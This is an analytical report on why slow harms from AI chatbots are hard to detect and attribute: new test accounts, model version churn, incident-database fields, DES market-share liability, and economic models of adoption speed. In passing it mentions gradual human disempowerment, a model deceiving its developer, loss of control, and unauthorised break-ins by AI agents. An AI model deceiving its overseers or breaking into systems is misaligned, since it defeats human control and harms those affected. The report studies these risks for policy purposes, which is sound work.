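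The two-year estimate is the least certain. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* says the data begin in 2022, so they end by the middle of 2025. The Decoder reports that AI use rose sharply around the release of two DeepSeek models in September 2024 and January 2025. Most pupils therefore had less than a year of exposure. Only those who started by mid-2023 could have had two years, and these early users may not be typical.

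### New accounts and old accounts

Testers can also get misleading results because their accounts are new. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, with a feature that notifies parents of dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the campaign group Common Sense Media, published a test of it on 6 October. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* reports that the testers created more than a dozen teen accounts, linked them to parent accounts, and entered explicit messages about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. None of the accounts produced an alert in sessions of up to an hour.

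The testers received four alerts during their wider testing, all from accounts with longer conversation histories. OpenAI told them afterwards that alerts begin only after a parent's account has been linked for three hours. The institute replied that this applied to some of its accounts but not all. Four alerts are too few for anyone outside OpenAI to tell whether the alerts depended on the longer histories or on something else about those accounts.

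The new accounts made the product look less safe than it may have been for established users. New accounts can also make a product look safer than it is if its safeguards weaken during long conversations, because the tester sees the safeguards before they weaken. Testing accounts of different ages would help with both problems and cost little compared with a year-long trial. Even this test took time. The institute published its results seven weeks after the launch, and OpenAI released new models on three dates in between.

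### Harms with no individual victim

In all these studies, researchers could at least question or examine the people who might have been harmed. Some proposed harms, however, would not fall on any identifiable person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when somebody spends evenings with a chatbot instead of friends, the friends lose company too, even if they have never used a chatbot. If enough people did this, communities could lose some of the trust and mutual help that depend on regular contact. The researchers did not measure this possibility.

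*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may be cheaper or better than what came before, and nobody has to intend the overall result. People's loss of influence in one area can also spread to others. For example, companies that no longer depend on human workers may use their wealth to influence the law.

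If they are right, tests before release are almost useless against this harm. One more model changes the balance only slightly, and there is no injured user to report it. Comparing the model with its predecessor would not help, because the predecessor was part of the same trend. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) similarly argues that some harms arise from interactions between models, markets and institutions and cannot be traced to any one component. Paz adds that such changes may be hard to reverse by the time they become visible.

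One objection is that all this is conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues present a chain of reasoning, and Paz's paper contains no data. Institutions have also adapted to earlier machines that replaced human work, and voters could restrict AI if they saw their influence shrinking. A theory that predicts no visible harm for years is also hard to refute, which is a reason to trust it less.

Some evidence supports the first steps of the argument. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 7.7% of the written answers from people without AI mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. This is a small, measured case of AI replacing human participation. It is still far from a government that no longer needs its citizens, and no study has yet measured the steps in between. Passing a release test doesn't show whether this risk is real, because a model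 would get the same score whether Kulveit and colleagues are right or wrong.

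## Which model caused a harm that appears years later?

If a developer replaces its flagship model every 11 weeks, a person who uses its chatbot for two years will talk to about ten models. Many people also use rival chatbots, or apps that run on another company's model. If one of these people becomes ill, researchers may be able to show that chatbots can cause the illness but not which model caused it.

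How much it matters which model caused a harm depends on what people want to know. A developer can remove a harmful feature that all its models share without finding out which one caused the harm. But a court usually has to decide who must pay, and a developer that wants to know whether last year's fix worked has to compare the versions before and after it.

### Version, date and length of use

Suppose all of a chatbot's users start with version A on the same day, then move to version B after four months and to version C after eight. Doctors record 2 new cases of an illness per 10,000 users per month while people use A, 4 while they use B and 6 while they use C.

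Three explanations would each produce rates of 2, 4 and 6 for the successive versions. Each version may be more harmful than the last. Doctors may have learned to ask about chatbots, and so recorded more cases as the year went on, whichever version people were using. Or the risk may grow with every month of use, on any version.

A researcher might write the monthly rate as a sum of three effects:

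*V*(version) + *D*(date) + *U*(months of use).

When everybody starts and upgrades together, the date determines both the version and the months of use. The researcher can lower the effect of version B by any amount, raise the effect of the dates on which people used it by the same amount, and get the same predictions. Recruiting more users doesn't help, because more users would only make the estimates of the same three rates more precise.

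The researcher needs people whose version, date and length of use do not all change together. The developer could keep a random half of the users on A for another four months. People who join in month 5 and start on B are also useful, because they use the same version on the same dates as existing users but have been users for less time. The table shows the rate that each explanation predicts for months 5 to 8.

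| Group | Version B is worse | Doctors record more cases | Risk grows with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to B in month 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Kept on A | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| New users, on B from the start | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These comparisons work only if the groups are otherwise alike. Random selection makes the first two groups similar, but new users may differ from early adopters. People who choose to stay on an older model are a worse comparison. Some paying customers objected when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and people who object to losing a model are probably more attached to it than most users. A study that compared them with people who upgraded could mistake the attachment that made them stay for an effect of the model.

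If the illness takes four months to develop, the cases in months 5 to 8 result from people using A in months 1 to 4, and both halves show the same rate. The halves begin to differ only in month 9, by which time the developer has moved everyone to a newer version. The researcher then needs a record of which version each person was using four months earlier.

Developers also complete rollouts too quickly for such comparisons. OpenAI gave the flattering GPT-4o update to all users in two days. If a developer staggered an upgrade over three weeks, some users would get only three weeks more of the old version than others. If harm is proportional to time spent with a version, detecting the effect of those three weeks would take about 300 times as many people as detecting the effect of an extra year ((52/3)² ≈ 300).

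### Whether chatbots can cause an illness and whether one did

Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether a kind of product can cause an illness, from specific causation, which is whether it caused one person's illness. Studies of large groups can establish the first without settling the second. Suppose that people who use chatbots heavily develop an illness at *r* times the rate of otherwise similar people. If chatbots add new cases, and do not merely bring forward illnesses that people would have developed anyway, they account for a share of the heavy users' cases equal to

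(*r* − 1) / *r*.

With *r* = 1.5, this is one third. Among 300 heavy users with the illness, chatbots would have caused about 100 of the cases, but nobody could tell from the statistics which ones. A patient who brought only this figure to a US court would normally lose, because the usual standard requires proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. A regulator could still act on the figure, since preventing a third of the cases is worthwhile even if nobody can identify the people who benefit.

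Evidence about an individual case can tell us more about what caused the harm than an average across many people. For example, a chat log may show that a chatbot encouraged a user's delusion on the night the delusion became severe. But the log often won't reliably record which version of the model was replying.

### Different behaviour under the same name

A product's name doesn't reliably identify the model version behind it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. Each version was asked whether 1,000 numbers were prime and told to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

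In March, GPT-4 followed an instruction to work step by step through whether a number was prime, writing 638 characters on average. In June it ignored the instruction and wrote about four. The June version called almost every number composite, and it was right about half the time because half of the numbers were prime. The change in how the model followed instructions was enough to make its answers much less reliable, so it had not necessarily become worse at arithmetic.

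Chen and colleagues chose a few simple tasks to show that large changes could happen, so their results do not measure how much ChatGPT typically changed. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a broader project that recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts the project found on common benchmarks were under 5%.

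OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering has since confirmed that a model's behaviour can change substantially while its name stays the same. Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions because OpenAI offered them separately through its API. Someone who used ChatGPT between March and June 2023 could not have made the same comparison afterwards from memory.

### Flaws that pass to the next model

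A flaw that began several versions earlier can also harm a person. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example of such a flaw. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch, which did not look alarming at the time.

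The habit became stronger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI looked again and found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The company had trained this personality with a reward signal that tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned goblins or gremlins.

That reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins also increased in answers without it. OpenAI explains that developers can reuse a model's answers as training examples, so a habit rewarded in one setting can spread to others. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. The company had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming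 tool, to suppress these mentions.

OpenAI released models on five dates, from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5. If their habit of mentioning goblins had been dangerous, any resulting harm from GPT-5.5 would have come from a training decision made before GPT-5.1. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 would have shown that the habit was growing but not where it came from, since both models had it. OpenAI could trace the habit because a computer can count the word "goblin", but a tendency to make users dependent would have no such keyword.

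A model's flaws might also pass to later models through public use. People publish the answers they like, and developers train later models on text from the web. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that users' choices then work like a reward signal that nobody designed. They prove that training a model only on its accepted answers changes it in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest.

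Corrêa and colleagues tested the idea on planning puzzles with a small model, Qwen3 4B. A program checked the model's solutions, and they trained each generation on the valid ones from all earlier generations. By the fifth generation, the model solved about three times as many puzzles as at the start in two domains, and five times as many in the third. They warn that a bias in what people accept could accumulate in the same way. They didn't test this, and their program judged solutions by fixed rules, unlike ordinary users.

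### What incident reports record

Investigators often lack the records they need to identify which version of a model was involved. Users delete conversations, and so do companies, partly to protect privacy. A company that builds an app on somebody else's model may not have recorded when it switched versions. Even if investigators know the version, the developer may have retired it before anyone recognised the harm.

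Public databases of AI incidents rarely show which model version was involved. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists the data fields in two of the main ones, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Both record the date, the developer and the deployer, which is the organisation that put the system into use. AIAAIC adds the system's name and year of release. Neither has a field for the model version. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database also lacks a field for the application's name. An editor can mention a version in the free-text description, but researchers cannot use those mentions to sort thousands of incidents by version.

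*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares proposals for official reports of AI incidents. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants these reports to include technical documents such as model cards, which describe how a developer built and tested a model. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, emphasises how people were using the system more.

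The European Commission has gone furthest towards recording versions. Its draft form for AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate boxes for the model, serial number, batch number, software version and firmware version. This format suits a device that failed on a particular day, but it would be hard to use for a harm that built up over ten versions.

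The Commission has a separate form for the most powerful general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The commitments behind that form require developers to name the model involved but do not specifically mention its version. Developers must keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years, but this does little to preserve evidence from the years before anyone recognised the incident.

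Many slow harms would never be officially reported. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues explain that this covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from catastrophic risks, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A chatbot gradually making its users dependent would not qualify. The EU's definition is wider, since it includes serious harm to health that an AI system causes indirectly. But the reporting deadline, normally 15 days for harm to health, has no effect until someone suspects the system.

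Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that requires the model's name and version. Reporters can repeat this part for each system that may have contributed, so they could list several versions. But a parent or doctor usually won't know the version, so the developer would have to supply it from its own records.

### DES and the missing manufacturer

People harmed by the drug DES could know what had harmed them but be unable to identify the manufacturer. American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) cites estimates that 1.5 to 3 million women took it during pregnancy. The drug could cause cancer in their daughters after a latency of at least 10 or 12 years.

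About 200 companies had made the drug DES, all from the same formula. Judith Sindell had developed a tumour and knew that her mother had taken DES, but not which company had made it. She alleged in her complaint that pharmacists had filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. The manufacturers had no records of the patients. Most similar cases were still pending. In all but two of the decided cases, the manufacturers had won because the daughters could not say which company had made the drug.

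In a 1948 California case, two hunters had fired towards the same man and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. The court held both liable unless one could prove that his shot had not hit the man. In Sindell's case, the real manufacturer might not have been in court at all, because the appeal involved only five of the 200 companies, so the judges extended the rule. If Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

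Suppose a manufacturer had 20% of the market and 100 daughters suffered equal harm. Its pills probably injured about 20 of them. If it pays 20% of the damages in all 100 cases, it pays roughly the right total, although in each case there is an 80% chance that another company made the pills. Three of the seven judges dissented because a company would have to pay even when it had probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. The majority replied that negligent manufacturers should bear the cost rather than an innocent victim, and that they had helped make proof unavailable by selling a drug with such delayed effects. The ruling allowed the case to go to trial without deciding whether the companies had been negligent.

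The rule would work badly for chatbots because it relied on the pills being identical. Two chatbots may carry very different risks, so dividing damages by market share could make a careful developer pay for harm caused by a careless one. Chatbot users also have an advantage over the daughters because they have accounts. If the account records survive, a court could look at how much a person used each product, which is more informative than each company's market share. Someone who has used only ChatGPT can sue OpenAI without naming a version. The problem in the DES cases would reappear mainly for people who used several companies' chatbots, or an app that kept changing its supplier.

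Regulators use batch numbers to avoid this kind of uncertainty with biological medicines, such as vaccines and antibodies. Living cells produce these medicines, so one batch can differ slightly from the next. EU rules therefore call for the brand name and batch number in reports of suspected side effects. If reports cluster in one batch, investigators can compare it with others and the manufacturer can recall it.

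Tracing a harm by batch number works best when a patient receives a few doses on known dates and a nurse writes down the numbers. Sindell could have used such a record to learn who made her mother's pills, if somebody had kept it for decades. A chatbot user effectively gets a new version every few weeks, so a useful record would have to cover the person's whole history of use.

### When the version does not matter

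For some harms, developers may not need to work out which past model harmed whom. Governments removed lead from all petrol without needing to know which company's petrol had exposed a particular child. Similarly, if chatbots harm people because they agree too readily, remember personal details or are available all night, almost every version may share the cause. Researchers can then study that feature directly, as Kirk and colleagues did by making five versions of one model that differed in warmth, and a developer could act on the results.

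This argument is strong when the feature is the cause and hardly changes between versions, but weaker when versions differ. Suppose one version in ten doubles the risk of an illness while people use it, and the other nine are harmless. A study that treats all ten as one product will find an average increase of only 10%. It may miss the effect or attribute it to a feature that the harmless versions share. The developer may then change that feature, making the product worse without protecting anyone.

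Developers also need to compare versions to find out whether a fix worked. To learn whether fewer people became ill after OpenAI retrained GPT-5 in October 2025, researchers would have to know which users had talked to which version.

### Version logs, preserved weights and privacy

The simplest remedy is to log which version each account used, on which dates and for how long. The log should also record the system prompt, the safety filters and settings such as memory, since these can change while the model stays the same. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers record version identifiers with each model's inputs and outputs, and keep a dated record of every change to the system. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025) similarly ask for the exact model and system version in incident reports, and for a change log with each new version.

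A log of versions and dates is much less sensitive than the conversations themselves, so a company could reasonably keep it for longer. It still shows when a person was awake, or how heavily she used a chatbot during a bad month. Removing names only partly protects users, because attackers can sometimes work out whose data they have, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Without the conversations, investigators also lose the evidence of what the chatbot said. Letting users download their own history would allow them to choose whether to keep it, although few would think to save it before they were harmed.

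A version number is also of limited use if nobody can run the model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and those it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had not seen another AI developer go this far.

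Storing a model's weights costs little compared with keeping the model in service. Anthropic says it retires old models because the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number offered. It kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes this as an exception. The commitment to preserve weights does not give outside researchers a right to use them.

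With access to an old model, investigators could test it on the kinds of conversation that had apparently harmed people and compare it with its successors. Ezell and colleagues note that reconstructing an incident may require the same software environment as well as the same model version. Even a perfect copy would show only how the model behaves, because investigators couldn't rerun the year in which a person came to depend on it.

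The promise also lasts only as long as Anthropic does. The DES manufacturers admitted in 1980 that they were probably not all still in business. A public archive could keep the weights after a developer closes, but each additional copy would give thieves another place to steal them from.

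## Does faster deployment teach society about harms sooner?

Wide, early use of an AI system reveals some harms sooner, but it also exposes more people to them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether society could learn about the harms another way and could stop using the system afterwards. Sam Altman defended early release in a 2025 interview quoted in the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). He accepted that some long-term risks are hard to imagine in advance, but believed that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

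Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto finds that society should often adopt AI faster to discover its harms, while Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT find that it should adopt AI slowly and wait for evidence. Their economic models differ mainly in whether people have to use AI to learn that it is harmful.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, examines the case where society can learn about harms only by using AI, which economists call learning by doing. In his model, a planner who wants the best for society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (everywhere).

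Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. AI is harmful with probability μ, in which case each unit also causes damage *d*. The damage is larger than the benefit, so a planner who knew that AI was harmful would not use it. The planner multiplies second-period results by δ, a number below 1, because they come later.

If AI is harmful, adopting it at rate *x* in the first period produces a signal of harm with probability *x*. Using it everywhere is certain to reveal the harm, and using it for half of all possible purposes has a 50% chance. If no signal appears, the planner lowers her estimate of the probability of harm to

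μ(1 − *x*) / (μ(1 − *x*) + 1 − μ).

Suppose that adoption is reversible, and the planner adopts AI everywhere in the first period. On average, that period is worth *b* − μ*d*. She then knows whether AI is harmful. She stops using it if it is, and otherwise continues and gains *b* again. The total is

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*,

which is at least zero when

μ ≤ (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*).

Gans's January 2024 draft has *d* − δ*b* in the denominator, but this does not follow from the payoff and can give a probability above 1.

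With *b* = 1, *d* = 2 and δ = 0.9, a planner who could not learn about harms would adopt AI only if the probability of harm was below 50%. The chance to learn raises that limit to about 66%. If the probability is 60%, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period but gains 0.36 in the second, for a total of 0.16. Half adoption loses only 0.1 in the first period, but it is much less informative and gains only 0.09 in the second, which makes it slightly worse than not adopting AI at all. The planner's best choice is therefore either full adoption or none.

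In the argument for speed, a mildly pessimistic planner accepts an expected loss now so that she can make a better decision later. The model adds up gains and losses across society, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the people harmed in the first period may not be the ones who benefit in the second.

### When adoption is hard to undo

In a second version of the model, the planner cannot reduce adoption below its first-period level, even if AI proves harmful. If she would adopt AI everywhere after seeing no signal, her expected payoff is

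(*x* + δ)(*b* − μ*d*) + δμ(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The last term is the value of learning. It is zero when *x* = 0, because nobody learns anything, and zero when *x* = 1, because the planner can no longer act on what she learns. Some adoption in between may therefore be best. The formula for the best intermediate rate, which the draft also misprints, is

*x* = ½ + (*b* − μ*d*) / (2δμ(*d* − *b*)).

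With the same figures as before, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 45% would adopt AI for 62% of uses in the first period. At 52% she would adopt it for 46%, and above about 55% she would not adopt it at all. Without the chance to learn, an optimist would adopt AI everywhere and a mild pessimist would avoid it, so the chance to learn makes the optimist more cautious and the mild pessimist bolder.

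Most real decisions can be reversed, but at a cost. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) study a regulator who learns the effects of an activity only after allowing it, and can then pay to undo it. They show that the regulator should allow an activity with a negative expected value only if the cost of undoing it is low enough.

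In the example with a 60% probability of harm, the expected payoff falls from 0.16 to 0.16 − 0.6*k*, so trying AI is worthwhile only if *k* is below about 0.27, roughly a quarter of the benefit that AI brings in one period. If *k* were 0.5, the regulator should refuse permission at the start, but should still undo the activity if somebody had already allowed it.

Firms can also raise *k* themselves. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that Facebook began integrating its platform with WhatsApp after buying it, which would make it more expensive to separate the two. An AI developer could do the same by building a chatbot into the email and office software that companies use every day. But the threat of reversal can deter firms from starting something useful. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that a regulator should sometimes promise not to review its decision, or to review it leniently.

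In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) tells policymakers that the unintended consequences of technology are often difficult to reverse. He recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, and reforms that would make AI adoption easier to reverse. This advice is more cautious than the all-or-nothing result of his reversible model.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be a disaster that causes damage in every sector using it, and some of those sectors will be unable to switch back.

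If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. The longer society goes without one, the less likely it is that there will ever be one. The probability μ therefore falls according to

dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ).

The level of adoption does not appear in this equation, so society learns at the same rate whether nobody or everybody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification, but consider it reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning". Under this assumption, early adoption produces output but no information, and it can leave a sector stuck with a harmful technology.

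A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped:

*N* − *O* > μλη [*O* / (ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1)*N* / (ρ − *g*ₙ)].

Here *N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and *D* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. This version assumes that the new technology suits every sector equally well.

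In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average (λ = 0.05). Half the sectors cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and society discounts the future at 4%.

For the least dangerous sector, where damage equals output, the expected loss at the start is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 / (0.04 − 0.02), or 25% of the old technology's output. Even this sector should not switch until the new technology is 25% more productive than the old one. Both technologies start equally productive in the example, so no sector should switch for years.

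Surprisingly, the formula implies that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly when its damages are large. Damage grows with the technology's capability, so a trapped sector suffers more each year. Each unit of annual damage in excess of output counts as 1 / (ρ − *g*ₙ) units of present loss, which is about 71 units if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. The most dangerous sectors should therefore wait until the chance of disaster falls below 14% with the slower technology and 2% with the faster one, however productive the technology has become.

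Applying the formula year by year gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched:

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

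Acemoglu and Lensman say full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster-growing one. Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier, because it becomes more productive than the old technology sooner. The result that faster growth delays full adoption also depends on large damages. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

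These figures are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman write that the true values are hugely uncertain. They got the 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. ChatGPT has spread far faster than this schedule, but many people can try a chatbot without a whole sector depending on it.

### The assumption that divides the models

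Gans shows that his model gives advice much like Acemoglu and Lensman's if the planner learns from a laboratory instead of from real use. The laboratory has a fixed chance of discovering the harm during the first period. The table shows how widely the planner should adopt AI in that period if the laboratory has a 50% chance of finding a real harm and the benefit, damage and discount are the same as before.

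| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 45% | Full | Full | 62% | Full | None |
| 52% | None | Full | 46% | None | None |
| 60% | None | Full | None | None | None |
| 70% | None | None | None | None | None |

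At 60%, with reversible adoption, the planner should adopt AI everywhere if she can learn only by using it, and wait if she can learn from laboratory research. At 45%, with irreversible adoption, she should adopt AI for 62% of uses if waiting would teach her nothing, and wait if she can learn from laboratory research. Her fears and the stakes are the same within each comparison, so the difference comes entirely from how she learns.

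The models therefore conflict less than their conclusions imply. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help society learn, and suggest this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans agrees that an optimist should be cautious when adoption is irreversible.

Wider adoption doesn't make a harm appear faster in the people it affects in either model. In Gans's model, it makes a signal more likely by the end of a fixed period, and that signal always arrives before the next decision. The case for faster deployment is weaker if the signal can arrive after that decision. His model also concerns how widely people use AI, not how often developers release new AI models; a developer could have a billion users and release one model a year.

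### Why firms adopt too fast

Both models describe what a planner should do, but private companies decide when to release AI. A company that bears only part of the damage has too little reason to wait, even if it has no competitors. Economists call the damage that falls on others an externality.

In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, firms count only the square root of the damage multiple, so a firm that would cause damage of four times output acts as if the damage would be only twice output. By their formula, every sector would then switch after about 30 years instead of just over 40 with the slower technology, and after about 40 years instead of almost 60 with the faster one.

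Sectors where AI could do serious damage may also be the first to adopt it, because firms ignore some of that damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A government could correct this by taxing each sector for the expected damage that its firms ignore, if it knew enough to set the taxes. A single tax rate for all sectors would slow adoption but could not change which sectors adopt first. A simpler policy is to keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

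Guerreiro and colleagues add a second reason for excessive speed: developers may be more optimistic than everyone else. Making developers pay for the harm they cause can give them the right incentives if they and society agree about the risks. But suppose society expects a product to cause $100 million of damage and its developer expects $10 million. The developer plans to pay $10 million, and may release a product it would have withheld if it shared society's view. Limited liability makes this worse, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

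A tax on expected damage could correct for the developer's optimism if the government knew what the developer believed. But the tax would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, so they would hide their optimism.

Another problem is that users may overlook harm to themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of people who rely on AI for immediate results and neglect the long-run effects on their memory and independence. Because these users overlook the harm, the developer can charge them full price. If they noticed it, they would pay less for the product, and the developer would have a reason to reduce the harm.

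But companies also don't capture all the benefits of their products, which can make them too cautious. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, consider products such as vaccines, which help people who never bought them. If the manufacturer had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit, it would give up on good products too early. Acemoglu and Lensman avoid this complication by assuming that firms receive the full value of their output. Whether AI companies release products too quickly therefore depends on how much of the harm and how much of the benefit falls on others, and that balance is very different for a system that helps cure a disease than for one that keeps a teenager talking all night.

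### A restricted trial, then a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. When the expected harm is small compared with the benefit, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it limits the product to a set number of users, then decides from the results whether to allow a wide release or order the developer to withdraw the product. In their model this produces the best outcome for society, and the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes.

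A small trial can work because the first users provide the most information. In the model, a trial with *m* users has a probability of

(*m* / κ)^α

of being informative, where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result and α is less than 1. Suppose that κ is the whole population and α is ½. A trial with 4% of the population then has a 20% chance of being informative. If an informed decision is worth 0.4 for each person in the population, and each trial user suffers an expected net loss of 1, the trial gains 0.08 per person in the population and costs 0.04. Testing on everyone would gain 0.4 and cost 1.

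Gans assumes that the chance of a signal rises in proportion to adoption. Under that assumption, the 4% trial would gain only 0.016 and would not be worth running. This partly explains why his planner chooses all or nothing when adoption is reversible, while Guerreiro and colleagues favour a small trial. Guerreiro and colleagues' assumption is more realistic for common harms. If a harm affects one user in a hundred, a trial with 10,000 people is very likely to include some victims, and another million users would add little to the chance of a signal.

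Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy will block useful products, and a developer with better information cannot overrule it. They also assume that the harm seen in the trial equals the long-run harm on average. This assumption suits acute incidents but not harms from cumulative exposure, which a short trial would understate.

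In their model, a trial has no role if nobody can reverse a release, so the regulator approves or forbids the product based on what it already knows. This is a narrow view of irreversibility. In Gans's irreversible case, a planner cannot withdraw AI from its first users but can still decide not to extend it to others.

Some developers already restrict early access voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks before a wider release. They say when they first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that companies would do this.

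Henry and colleagues model the same choice as a continuous process in which a planner keeps updating the probability that a product is good. Before release, she abandons the product if the probability falls to a low threshold and approves it if the probability rises to a high one. After release, she keeps learning from the product's use and withdraws it if the probability falls below a third threshold between those two. In their model, a firm earns the same whether its product is good or bad, so without regulation it would skip testing, release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

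They compare three policies: making the firm pay for harm, ordering it to withdraw a bad product, and requiring approval before release. If a product brings little benefit to people other than its buyers, the best approach combines approval and withdrawal rules with liability, which discourages firms from pursuing unpromising products. If it brings large benefits to others, the regulator should drop liability and set more lenient standards, so that firms have enough reason to develop it.

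By this reasoning, liability suits companion chatbots well, because most of the benefit goes to the user. But approval and withdrawal rules are more useful where victims cannot show what harmed them.

### Which AI harms require real use?

Gans explains that lab learning works best when conditions in the lab resemble those outside, and is harder when AI affects human behaviour. A lab can measure how a pupil uses a chatbot for an afternoon, but not how schools change their exams once every pupil has a chatbot. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his article, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without deployment.

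Unauthorised break-ins by AI agents are closer to the kind of harm that developers can learn about in the lab. Developers could have found the 2026 incidents sooner by searching their own records, without releasing the models to anyone.

Detecting emotional dependence requires real use, but not by the whole population. Kirk and colleagues found growing attachment in a four-week trial with about 2,000 people. The restricted trial in Guerreiro and colleagues' model suits a harm like this better than Gans's rapid adoption, provided the trial lasts long enough.

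The strongest argument for wide adoption is that it can reveal rare harms. A trial with 10,000 people will almost certainly miss a severe reaction that affects one user in a million, so Gans's assumption that more use makes discovery more likely is reasonable.

Partial adoption can reveal more about harm than full adoption. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, but researchers have not settled whether it causes delusions, partly because it is hard to find similar people who do not use chatbots. If researchers compare users with non-users in a population of fixed size, the precision of the comparison is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share who use the product. Precision is greatest when half of them use it and falls to zero when everyone does. Gans assumes the opposite, that full adoption reveals harm with certainty.

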